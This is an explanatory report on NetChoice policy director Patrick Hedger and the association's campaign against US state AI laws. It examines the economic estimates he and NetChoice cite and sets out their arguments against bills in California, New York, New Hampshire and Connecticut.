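# Patrick Hedger and NetChoice's opposition to state AI regulation

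## Who is Patrick Hedger, and what does NetChoice do?

Patrick Hedger is director of policy at NetChoice, a trade association in Washington, D.C., whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. NetChoice opposes most of the AI bills that come before US state legislatures and wants Congress to set one national rule instead. Hedger signs the association's submissions to the White House on AI. In them he warns of a "patchwork", the term opponents of state regulation use for many differing state laws that apply to the same product. He says this patchwork burdens American companies and helps their foreign rivals.

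### Career

Hedger came to NetChoice from the free-market movement. According to his staff biography, NetChoice's *Patrick Hedger*, he was director of policy at the FreedomWorks Foundation, the educational arm of a group that helped to organise the Tea Party protests. He was also a research fellow in technology and telecommunications at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against business regulation. In 2020 he joined the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a non-profit that describes itself as a watchdog for taxpayers and consumers, according to a speaker page, D.C. Bar's *Patrick Hedger*. The alliance promoted him from vice president of policy to executive director on 11 January 2022, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's press release *TPA Announces New Executive Director, Director of Telecom Policy, and Press Secretary* (2022). He has a bachelor's degree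 in government and international politics and a master's in public policy, both from George Mason University. His biography lists his fields as antitrust, content moderation and free speech, data privacy and economic policy, but does not mention AI among them.

Hedger publicly sided with NetChoice before he joined its staff. On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in two cases that NetChoice and another trade association had brought against Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final decision on the laws, but the majority treated moderation as expression that the First Amendment protects. Hedger called the opinion "an unambiguous win for online expression and property rights" in the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Applauds the Defense of Free Speech and Property Rights* (2024).

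Hedger almost certainly joined NetChoice after the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, so NetChoice's case against the bill was his colleagues' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. NetChoice announced the hiring of Hedger and Bartlett Cleland, its new general counsel, in an undated release. Axios' *Tech Policy* (2024) reported both hires on 1 November in a monthly round-up of job moves, so the announcement probably came in October.

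### Members and money

NetChoice started in 2001 as a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to electronic commerce. It first worked on issues such as taxes on internet sales and travel bookings, and it was suing states long before they were writing AI bills. NetChoice's *About Us* describes a suit against Maine over a law on minors' use of online services. NetChoice won an injunction, and Maine repealed the law in 2010.

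*Declaration of Bartlett Cleland* (Cleland, 2024), given to a federal court on 12 November 2024, is the fullest sworn account of the association. It lists more than thirty members, including Google, Amazon, Meta, X, Netflix, PayPal, Airbnb and the self-driving car company Waymo. xAI, the AI company that X's owner Elon Musk founded, is not on the list. By January 2026, OpenAI, Discord, Duolingo and JPMorgan Chase were also members. So NetChoice represents some of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and many more that mostly use AI in their products.

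It is unclear how far NetChoice speaks for each of its members. Hedger's filings carry a notice that its views are not necessarily theirs, so a NetChoice comment cannot be taken as the position of Google or OpenAI. But Cleland told the court that he works with the chief executive, the board and the members to choose legislative and regulatory priorities.

NetChoice is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a non-profit business league that pays no income tax on its dues and may lobby freely. According to the tax data in ProPublica's *Netchoice*, its revenue rose from $3.2 million in 2020 to $14.6 million in 2021 and $34.1 million in 2022, then fell to $15.3 million in 2023 before rising to $22.6 million in 2024. Nearly all of this appears on the forms as "contributions", presumably members' dues and extra payments, but the payers' names are not in the public data. The jump began in the year NetChoice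 sued Florida and Texas. Litigation is the obvious explanation, though it cannot be confirmed from the summary figures. Salaries made up only about $2 million of the $31.6 million that NetChoice spent in 2022.

Some of NetChoice's money goes to other advocacy groups. Issue One, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, reports in *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* that NetChoice gave $580,000 in 2024 to Patriot Voices, a group founded by former senator Rick Santorum and his wife. Patriot Voices was fighting a federal bill on children's online safety, and the grant made up more than three quarters of what it raised that year. In 2023 NetChoice supplied all of the $210,000 raised by the Stop Child Predators Coalition. Issue One is an opponent of NetChoice and picked its examples accordingly, but the sums come from tax returns. Neither grant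 is about AI, but both are a reason to check who funds a small, unfamiliar group when it takes NetChoice's side.

### How a state bill becomes law, and where NetChoice steps in

A legislator introduces a state bill in one chamber. A committee usually considers it first and holds a hearing where outsiders can testify. If the committee approves the bill, the whole chamber votes, and then the other chamber repeats the process. (Nebraska has only one chamber.) The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Legislatures can override a veto, in most states with a two-thirds vote, but they seldom do. A new law often takes effect months later. The state's attorney general normally enforces it, and some laws add a private right of action, which lets individuals sue.

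NetChoice's first method is to testify while a bill is in committee. On 3 March, NetChoice (2026) testified against SB 5, an AI bill in Connecticut. It told the committee that the state's unfair trade practices and data privacy laws already dealt with the risks, and asked legislators to keep only the bill's educational provisions. A bill is easiest to stop or shrink at this stage because a handful of committee members can do it. If the bill passes anyway, NetChoice can still write to the governor to ask for a veto.

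NetChoice files its lawsuits after the governor has signed a bill, and often before the law takes effect. The case in which Cleland gave his declaration is typical. California enacted SB 976, a law on "addictive" social media feeds for minors, on 20 September 2024, to take effect on 1 January 2025. NetChoice sued on 12 November and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law during the case. The trial judge blocked only a few provisions, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of the law standing.

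Foster (2026) announced NetChoice's latest suit in *NetChoice Sues New York* on 13 November. It challenges a law that will make websites display warnings written by the state. By then, the litigation menu on NetChoice's website listed 27 cases, against 18 states and the city of Chicago. None of the case titles mentions artificial intelligence. Most of the suits whose subject is clear from the title or press coverage concern social media, and NetChoice usually argues that the state is restricting or compelling speech.

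That argument has lately had mixed results. In February 2026 a federal court in Virginia sided with NetChoice against a one-hour daily limit on social media for children under 16. In June the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio on a similar law, a decision that Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, attribute to moral panic. Florida won most of its appeal in October. A free speech claim is probably weaker against many AI laws than against social media laws. A rule that makes an employer check its hiring software for bias offers much less basis for a First Amendment challenge than a rule about what a chatbot may tell a user, which does affect speech. NetChoice is still preparing for AI cases. When it hired the litigator Corbin Barthold, it named "the next generation of AI regulation" among the legal battles ahead. It also filed a brief urging a federal appeals court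 to hear an appeal by the AI company Anthropic in a copyright suit brought by authors.

The remaining method is public comment, where Hedger's role is easiest to see. Federal agencies publish requests for information or draft rules, and anyone may submit a reply for the public record. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules were hindering AI. *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2025), submitted on 27 October, lists policies left over from President Biden's term that Hedger wanted the government to withdraw or rewrite. One was a set of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. Hedger objected that phrases in it such as "societal risks" were impossibly vague, and that civil rights law already forbids discrimination whatever technology a company uses.

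Other people at NetChoice do most of its work in the states. Amy Bos, vice president of government affairs, leads the association's dealings with state and federal lawmakers, according to NetChoice. She signed *Testimony in Opposition* (Bos, 2026), which went to a Washington State committee in January. Zach Lilly is director of government affairs, and his job, according to NetChoice's *Zach Lilly*, is to work out with members what proposed legislation would mean. In Virginia, where lobbyists have to register, VPAP's *NetChoice* lists only Bos and the association's president, Steve DelBianco, with AI among their subjects. Paul Taske runs the litigation centre. The split between state and federal work is loose, since ProPublica also lists Bos and Lilly among NetChoice's federal lobbyists, and Cleland's duties cover both levels. Still, a NetChoice statement about a particular state bill is more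 likely to come from Bos, Lilly or Cleland than from Hedger.

### Why the states moved first

States began to legislate on AI largely because Congress did not. A federal bill must pass both houses, and most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. In many states, one party controls both chambers and the governor's office, and the session's fixed end date forces decisions. States also already write much of the law that applies to AI, on consumer protection, insurance, employment and schools, so a legislator who hears complaints about a chatbot or a hiring tool can add a rule to existing law. The pattern has continued. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while Governor Newsom of California acted on a wave of technology bills, and Florida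 went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

NetChoice therefore has to take part in many hearings and possibly many lawsuits, each of which settles the matter in one state at best, while a single act of Congress could settle it nationwide.

### What preemption is

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute that expressly forbids states to regulate some subject. Courts can also find preemption without such a statement if federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state law, if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose.

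Many federal actions do not override state law. A bill that has passed only one house of Congress has no legal force. A federal agency can preempt state law with a regulation, but only within powers that Congress has given it. A president's executive order can tell federal officials to sue states, or to withhold money where a statute allows it, but it cannot by itself cancel a state law. A voluntary agreement between companies and the White House, such as the accord on model safety that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, cannot cancel a state law either.

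Even a federal statute may leave states plenty of freedom. A federal floor sets a standard that every company must meet but lets states require more, while a ceiling prevents states from going further. A moratorium, like the one Congress considered in 2025, bars states from enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule to replace them. NetChoice wants to limit state AI regulation, so a floor would do little for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Congress was considering a floor after technology companies had lost the preemption fight in the Senate and in Connecticut.

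Hedger has also proposed a weaker measure that needs no vote in Congress. He recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, rewrite its voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. Some state laws refer to the guide. Colorado's AI law, as his comment describes it, gave companies that followed the guide a defence if the state took action against them, so a rewrite may change what counts as good conduct in Colorado without a vote there. Hedger recommended it for roughly this reason, as a way to reduce the differences between states until a full federal framework exists. His evidence was slightly out of date. The passage he quoted, from a law firm's article of September 2024, also counts SB 1047 among the laws that refer to the guide, but Newsom had vetoed that bill a year before Hedger filed.

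### Developers and deployers

The same passage covers both main targets of AI legislation. The California bill targeted developers, the companies that train AI models, while the Colorado provision targeted deployers, the companies that build a model into a product or use it on customers, applicants or employees. If a bank buys a language model from OpenAI and uses it to sort loan applications, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. Google is often both, because it trains its own models and puts them into its search engine.

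NetChoice has reason to care about laws governing AI developers and laws governing businesses that use AI, because its members include both. It makes sense to require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, since they control its training. If a bank uses software to reject an applicant, it makes sense for the bank to have to explain why, because it knows what the decision was and who made it.

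The distinction also determines how much state law a preemption bill would block. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports, states could not write or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. As worded, the draft would suspend a state law on how models are trained, but probably not one on how banks use them to judge borrowers.

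## Why does Hedger say regulation harms innovation, and does the evidence support him?

Hedger argues that the United States leads in technology because its governments let companies build first and regulated them later, and that a rush of AI laws would end that lead. He made the case most fully in *Request for Information on an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Hedger, 2025), comments he sent to the White House on 14 March 2025. He repeated much of it in his October comments on federal rules, *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (Hedger, 2025), and added Europe as a warning. The general argument is plausible, but the numbers he and NetChoice use to support it are mostly poor, and at least one rests on an arithmetic error.

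### The argument, step by step

Hedger starts from permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try new technology by default and that governments deal with problems if they appear. He takes the definition from a 2016 policy brief by Adam Thierer and Michael Wilt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. The definition makes an exception where there is a "compelling case" that an invention will do serious harm. The principle therefore allows some AI laws, but it puts the burden of proof on the legislators who want them.

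He adds a second principle, regulatory humility. He says regulators should not try to predict the future or list every way someone might misuse a technology. If harms appear, the rules should be "targeted, incremental, and sectoral", and they should not change suddenly, because instability puts investors off. He argues that today's car industry would probably not exist if all of today's car regulations had applied to the Ford Model T. He is probably right, but the example does little to support his case against state regulation, because states were already registering cars and setting speed limits when Ford launched the Model T in 1908. The industry grew up under dozens of different state laws, and federal safety standards came only in the 1960s.

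Waiting for harms to appear is also a bad plan if the first harm is very large. Hedger answers that existing law can deal with high-risk failures. Medical AI must follow health privacy law, lenders must follow fair credit laws, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make false claims about AI. Victims of deepfakes can sue for defamation. He accepts that some uses of AI may need new rules, but wants existing agencies to write them, each for its own field. He supports this by citing a bipartisan House task force and his own post of 6 January 2025, "The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI".

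This is a good argument against a law that only repeats an existing ban on discrimination, but a weaker one against a law that helps people use that ban. A woman rejected by a hiring program would struggle to sue if she didn't know a program was involved, and Colorado's original AI law would have made the employer tell her. Nothing on Hedger's list deals with how companies train powerful models. He also relies on technology to fix the problems it creates, and states as fact that AI can detect deepfake audio with 99% success. His source is a news story about a claim by Pindrop, which makes the detector.

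Hedger next argues that differing state laws raise costs, because companies that operate nationwide have to track many standards, some contradictory, and often need specialist lawyers. He says this is hardest on startups and small firms. He made the point about state privacy laws in March and extended it to AI in October, when he said a 50-state patchwork creates "impossible compliance burdens".

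Finally, Hedger points to competition from China. In March he called America's lead in AI "tenuous" and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose release President Trump had described as a wake-up call. When he filed the October comments, NetChoice quoted him as warning that Chinese rivals will not wait for Washington to remove the obstacles facing American companies. State AI laws cannot be the reason China caught up, since DeepSeek arrived before Colorado's law had taken effect. A small lead does make any future delay more harmful, but Hedger still needs to show how much delay a state law would cause.

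Opposing state AI laws is only part of Hedger's programme. He wants the government to settle its antitrust case against Google and undo merger reporting rules that he says add $350 million in filing costs. He also wants it to give tax relief on equipment and research, repeal a Biden order that attached wage and clean energy conditions to data centres, and pass a national privacy law that overrides the states' own.

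### Is Europe a warning?

Hedger cites figures from Europe but gives none for what state AI laws cost American companies. In October he wrote that compliance takes up 45% of European startups' tech costs, and that nearly two-thirds of them are delaying AI plans because they are unsure about regulation. His footnote names a 2025 report by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and the consultancy Strand Partners. According to Fortune's *Two-tier AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations* (2025), Strand Partners ran the surveys in the EU, Britain and Switzerland. Hedger's comments do not mention that Amazon is a member of NetChoice.

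The 45% figure is consistent with Amazon's others. Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* puts compliance at 40% of IT spending for businesses of all kinds, and Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI* puts it at 42%, based on a survey of 17,000 businesses the following year. But these are businesses' own estimates, and neither summary defines compliance. Hedger also cites the 45% directly after attacking the EU's AI Act, but the report came out in February 2025, the month the Act's first rules began to apply, so the figure can hardly measure that law's effect. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a different survey, in which nearly a quarter of founders had spent more than 30% of their budgets on compliance. A whole budget is not the same as tech costs, but 45% for a typical startup looks high by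 comparison.

NetChoice uses another European figure in NetChoice's *Congress*, an unsigned post from late 2025 that calls for a pause on state AI laws. It says small tech firms in the EU and Britain lose between $109,000 and $375,000 a year each because regulation delays their access to AI models and their own launches. The estimate comes from the App Association, a trade group that paid the polling firm TechnoMetrica to survey small tech firms. It has two parts. Lost revenue makes up $31,000 to $62,000, on the assumption that firms which lose clients lose 5 to 10% of their sales. The rest is money that firms would have saved if they had got new AI models sooner. For a delay of one year the association calculates:

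$1.75 million × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ $312,000

The formula multiplies a typical firm's yearly operating expenses by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%), the share of savings that supposedly depends on the delayed models (50%), and the share of the loss that firms cannot make up in other ways (70%). It leaves out the size of the saving, so it treats any firm that saves money with AI as if AI eliminated all its operating expenses. The association's own survey found a median saving of 8.9%, and including it cuts the $312,000 to about $28,000. The total then falls to between $38,000 and $90,000 a year, most of it from the assumed loss of sales.

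Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reported that nearly 60% of the European firms surveyed had suffered delays in product development because of regulation, compared with 44% of the American firms. NetChoice quotes the European figure but leaves out the American one. European firms still fared worse, but the gap is much smaller than the 60% figure alone suggests.

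Economists have produced better evidence for Hedger's claim, but he does not cite it. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) summarises research on the GDPR, the EU's data privacy law. After it took effect, venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17 to 26% compared with the United States, and each deal raised roughly a third less. A separate study found that many mobile apps left the market and launches of new ones halved. These studies measured outcomes rather than companies' opinions. However, they are about privacy law, and a fall in investment does not measure what the public gained in return.

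The main objection is that Europe lags for other reasons. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, and the investor Sten Tamkivi make this case in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (Uuk and Tamkivi, 2025). A founder can start a company online in Estonia in ten minutes for about €200, but in Belgium the notary alone costs over €1,000 and the process can take weeks. Uuk and Tamkivi also blame shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a culture that avoids risk. They say the AI Act's safety rules for the most capable models apply to about ten companies worldwide, all of which can afford them.

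Some of the European evidence supports Hedger. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's economy Uuk and Tamkivi cite, also listed complex regulation among the causes, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports Eurostat data showing that legal uncertainty is among the main barriers to using AI, along with a lack of expertise and worries about data privacy. So regulation is probably one cause among several. But much of the European complaint is about having 27 sets of national rules, which supports Hedger's case for a single set of rules more than his case for light regulation.

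### What would Colorado's law have cost?

NetChoice's post also gives two estimates of the damage from Colorado's AI law, which dealt with AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. One is that the country would lose 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 if such a law applied nationwide. The other is that Colorado alone would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion. The losses come to about $75,000 per lost job nationally and $175,000 in Colorado, which is an odd difference if the national estimate was scaled up from Colorado's.

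Part of the gap comes from comparing different measures. The $7 billion is economic output, which is close to total sales and so counts the same goods again at each stage of production. GDP leaves out this double counting. In their Colorado study for the Common Sense Institute, Young and colleagues put the GDP loss at just over $4 billion, or about $100,000 a job. The institute, founded by business and community leaders, describes itself as a voice for free enterprise.

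The other difference is in the assumptions. The national estimate comes from Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Both studies used the same economic model, REMI, but fed different things into it:

| Estimate | What the study assumed | Jobs lost | GDP lost | GDP per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Venture capital deals fall by 17% | 328 | $61 million | $186,000 |
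| Colorado | Each venture deal raises 39.6% less | 764 | $143 million | $187,000 |
| Colorado | Spending on personnel technology rises by 10% | 1,480 | $171 million | $116,000 |
| Colorado | The tech sector's growth falls by 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion | $181,000 |
| Colorado | Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | about 40,000 | over $4 billion | about $100,000 |
| National | Small firms' AI investment slows by 0.17% | 92,000 | not given | not given |
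| National | Productivity falls by 1% | 713,000 | $53.7 billion | $75,000 |

NetChoice chose the largest job loss from each study. The figure of 40,000 lost jobs depends on the assumption that the law would raise costs by 1% across finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Young and colleagues call this "highly conservative" and say they chose it partly because data were scarce. They do not show that complying would cost a hospital 1% of everything it spends. Their estimate of 1,480 lost jobs for personnel departments at least starts from real spending figures, though the 10% increase is also a guess.

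The national figure rests on an assumption that productivity would fall by 1%. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, used that assumption to calculate that similar rules would cost Florida $38 billion. Young and colleagues applied it to Colorado and noted that it was only an assumption. Crenshaw and Richards then wrote that the Colorado study "projects" a 1% decline, and applied it to the whole country. NetChoice's post went on to warn that one state's policy could slow national productivity by 1%, which nobody had estimated. The assumed loss is also very large. Young and colleagues quote forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 1.5% to productivity growth, so a 1% loss would cancel most or all of that gain.

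These different inputs mean the two estimates should not match, but they do not fully explain the remaining gap between $100,000 and $75,000 in GDP lost per job. In REMI, firms respond to lower productivity by hiring more people at first, which ought to make the loss per job larger in the national estimate, not smaller. Crenshaw and Richards do not publish enough of their calculation to explain the gap. The national figure is clearly not Colorado's scaled up, because Colorado has less than 2% of the US population, and 40,000 jobs there would become more than two million nationally. Some of that difference makes sense, because a company cannot avoid the law by moving to another state if every state has it.

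Nobody will be able to check the forecasts, because Colorado replaced the law with a lighter one in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). There is some evidence that the original law did damage anyway. An article published by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) cites a report from the chamber's own foundation, which indicates that the law's passage helped to drive tech companies out of the state. The chamber opposed the law, so it isn't a neutral source, but companies do sometimes move in anticipation of a rule. The article also repeats the estimate of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs, which comes from a scenario that applies the drop in the size of European venture deals after the GDPR to the growth of Colorado's whole tech sector. That is a very large leap.

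### Do clear rules help, and can companies cope with fifty of them?

Some critics think Hedger has the effect of regulation backwards. Ron De Jesus, a privacy officer at the data privacy company Transcend, argues in Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025) that people share data and adopt new products more readily when the law protects them. He gives examples, such as fingerprint scanners and smart home devices, but no measurements. His employer also benefits when companies need privacy tools.

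The better evidence for this view comes from the survey that NetChoice uses against Europe. In the App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), 61% of the 557 firms expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, and only 16% expected it to slow adoption. Most (59%) thought more rules would strengthen innovation, and 82% were at least somewhat confident that they could comply. NetChoice mentions none of these results. Hedger could fairly reply that the same firms also reported delays, and that fifty different laws would destroy the clarity they hoped for.

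Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, doubt that fifty laws would be so hard to follow. They point out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already deal with local regulation, and that AI companies comply with European rules much stricter than any state's. The comparison with cars and drugs is imperfect because federal agencies set most of the safety standards for both. Google's ability to comply with fifty laws also does not show that a company with ten employees could.

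Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI rules, and that a third would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with laws like Colorado's and California's. Owners' predictions about a hypothetical law are weak evidence, especially when a lobby against such laws publishes them. More concretely, Crenshaw and Richards say California's new rules on algorithms, privacy and cybersecurity will cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year. They then extend this cost to 29.2 million small businesses in other states, but a coffee shop in Ohio with no Californian customers has no reason to pay it.

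### Does NetChoice speak for small firms?

Sanders and Schneier say the patchwork argument serves a few near-monopolies, and Uuk and Tamkivi make a similar complaint about technology companies and their trade associations in Europe. NetChoice answers in its post that conflicting state laws would create a market in which "only the largest corporations will be able to operate". On this view, big companies can cope with a patchwork, but their small competitors need Congress to end it.

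This argument has some merit, because a legal review costs a small company a larger share of its income. But Hedger's own requests put large companies' problems first. Two of the three things he asked the government in March to do immediately were to settle the antitrust cases against large technology companies and to make mergers easier. He says easier mergers help startups, since investors often back a young company in the hope that a bigger one will buy it. That is true of some startups, but not of one that wants to compete with Google. In October he praised the way a popular AI product gathers data, improves and attracts more users, a cycle he called "very difficult for smaller, local competitors to match". He meant competitors abroad, but small American companies face the same cycle.

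If small firms were the main concern, legislators could exempt them. Colorado's law had some exceptions for small businesses. NetChoice evidently accepts a size limit as a sensible way to spare small companies, since its own model privacy bill covers only businesses that handle data on more than 10,000 people.

### What is left without the numbers?

Most of Hedger's argument does not depend on the estimates. He makes the case without the 45% figure in his March comments, and the job losses appear in NetChoice's unsigned post, not in either of his filings. Following one law is cheaper than following fifty with roughly the same requirements, whatever the exact saving. But this only supports having a single law, and a strict federal law would meet that need as well as a light one. To justify having few rules, Hedger needs evidence that AI regulation costs more than it is worth, and none of these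 studies compares the costs with the benefits.

Hedger's point about stability has the strongest support, and Colorado is a good example. The state passed its AI law in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026, and then replaced it before it took effect. Any company that prepared early spent money on rules that never applied.

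## Which state AI bills have Hedger and NetChoice opposed, and on what grounds?

Hedger has opposed AI bills in New Hampshire, New York and Connecticut, and his colleagues have opposed others in states from California to Tennessee. In nearly all their letters, they warn about costs and a patchwork of state laws. They also argue that states should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating the companies that train it, that many AI rules restrict free speech, and that the rules are too vague to follow. The vagueness complaint has the most support outside the industry, since Colorado's governor and attorney general had doubts about their state's law. The free-speech argument could block far more laws, but it relies on court cases about websites and social media.

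### Should states punish misuse or regulate development?

SB 1047 would have made the developers of the largest models take "reasonable care" to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. In August, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups asked Governor Newsom to veto it because it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They said legislators could hold bad actors directly responsible. They also called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet caused mass casualties by misusing a model, and quoted a research finding that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills".

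They were right that no such disaster had happened, but their confidence about what models could do looks less justified now. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the company's risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known kinds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is more direct evidence because it measured what people could do, but it tested models about a year older than Opus 5.5 and is weak evidence about people who already have some training. The danger is still unproven, but a leading developer now takes precautions against it, so "entirely theoretical" is too strong. The bill was meant to prevent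 a massacre, and punishing the attacker afterwards would not do that.

The groups had a better argument about which models the bill covered. The threshold depended partly on the "average market prices of cloud compute", but large customers negotiate their own prices. A developer could therefore have trouble telling whether the law applied to it.

In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (17 June 2025), Hedger asked Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the act covers developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They must publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. Hedger objected that the bill would make developers liable for crimes committed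 by people who misuse their models, writing, "We do not hold a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds."

But the law holds car manufacturers responsible for faulty brakes and requires their cars to meet safety standards before they go on sale. So the disagreement is about whether a model that helps someone build a weapon is more like a fast car or a defective one. Hedger also exaggerated the liability. A California legislative analysis describes the act's main fines (up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones) as penalties for breaking its transparency rules. However, the bill also required developers to prevent "unreasonable risk", and Hedger had some reason to worry about how a court would interpret that.

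NetChoice had already signed R Street Institute's joint letter against the bill, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), in May. The signatories reasonably asked why, if models are so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-supported university computing project. Their warning about "upstart model developers" is weaker, since very few start-ups have spent $100 million on computing.

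In a letter to Hochul that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published, parents who supported the act wrote that technology companies had fought rules on social media in the same way, and that the delay had harmed families. Hedger had wanted a veto, but Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature agreed to weaken it considerably. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her proposed text was almost identical to SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

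Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025). The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers of frontier models must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not set a level of safety that models must meet.

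NetChoice seems to have taken no public position on SB 53. On the day Newsom signed it, Lilly (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*, asked him to veto five other bills. Lilly described two of them, AB 1064 on children's chatbots and SB 7 on AI in the workplace, as "more of the same" after SB 1047, but did not mention SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists NetChoice as neither a supporter nor an opponent. It does list Chamber of Progress, which had signed the letter against SB 1047 with NetChoice, as an opponent.

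NetChoice likely had less reason to fight SB 53 because the bill required little change from the association's largest members. Anthropic supported the bill and told the committee that Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had similar safety policies. Newsom vetoed both of the AI bills on Lilly's list in October.

### Is what a chatbot says protected speech?

Hedger testified in person on 9 April 2025 against SB 263, a New Hampshire bill on chatbots and children that the state Senate had already passed. The New Hampshire General Court's *New Hampshire Senate Bill SB263* (2025) would make a chatbot provider guilty of the crime of endangering a child's welfare for any message intended to encourage the child to "imminently" engage in sexual conduct, drug or alcohol use, self-harm or violence. The child or a parent could sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The bill exempted chatbots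 that were part of video games or films.

Hedger objected that the bill would criminalise "otherwise lawful speech" because a chatbot had produced it, according to NetChoice. He also said that the guaranteed damages would invite frivolous lawsuits, and that companies would have to check their users' ages. NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises his written testimony, adds that the bill would stop small businesses across the state from adopting AI. This last claim is hard to believe, because the bill was aimed at services whose "sole purpose" is open-ended conversation with an AI, not at a shop that uses AI to answer customers' questions.

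Some of this speech would probably be illegal anyway. An adult who urges a child to have sex can go to prison, and the First Amendment does not protect speech that is intended and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking. Encouraging self-harm is a harder case. The bill's intent requirement was a flaw, but it also made the bill less threatening than Hedger suggested. Companies hardly ever intend their chatbots to encourage suicide, so the bill might have applied to almost nobody.

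CCIA (2025), another technology trade association, also sent the committee written opposition before the committee backed an amended bill by 17 votes to 1. The final House version, in New Hampshire General Court's *SB263 (2025) Detail* (2025), required that the company know of the harmful intent behind a message. Only the attorney general could sue, and companies had 90 days to fix a violation first. The House also attached an unrelated rule on evictions. The House passed this version by 202 votes to 168, but the Senate refused to accept it, according to the docket, New Hampshire General Court's *SB263-FN* (2025).

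Governor Kelly Ayotte still signed HB 143, a bill with the same purpose, on 1 August 2025, according to New Hampshire General Court's *HB143* (2025). The law applies only to companies that "knowingly" direct such messages at a child, according to Orrick's *New Hampshire*. This is a stricter test of what the company knew, but the law keeps the $1,000 minimum. Individuals can still sue, according to MultiState's *New Hampshire*.

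Hedger made the free-speech argument more fully in the March testimony he signed for NetChoice against Connecticut's SB 5 (2026). The bill covered frontier models, hiring software and AI companions, which are chatbots designed for personal relationships. It barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot could put "validation of the user's beliefs" ahead of factual accuracy or the user's safety.

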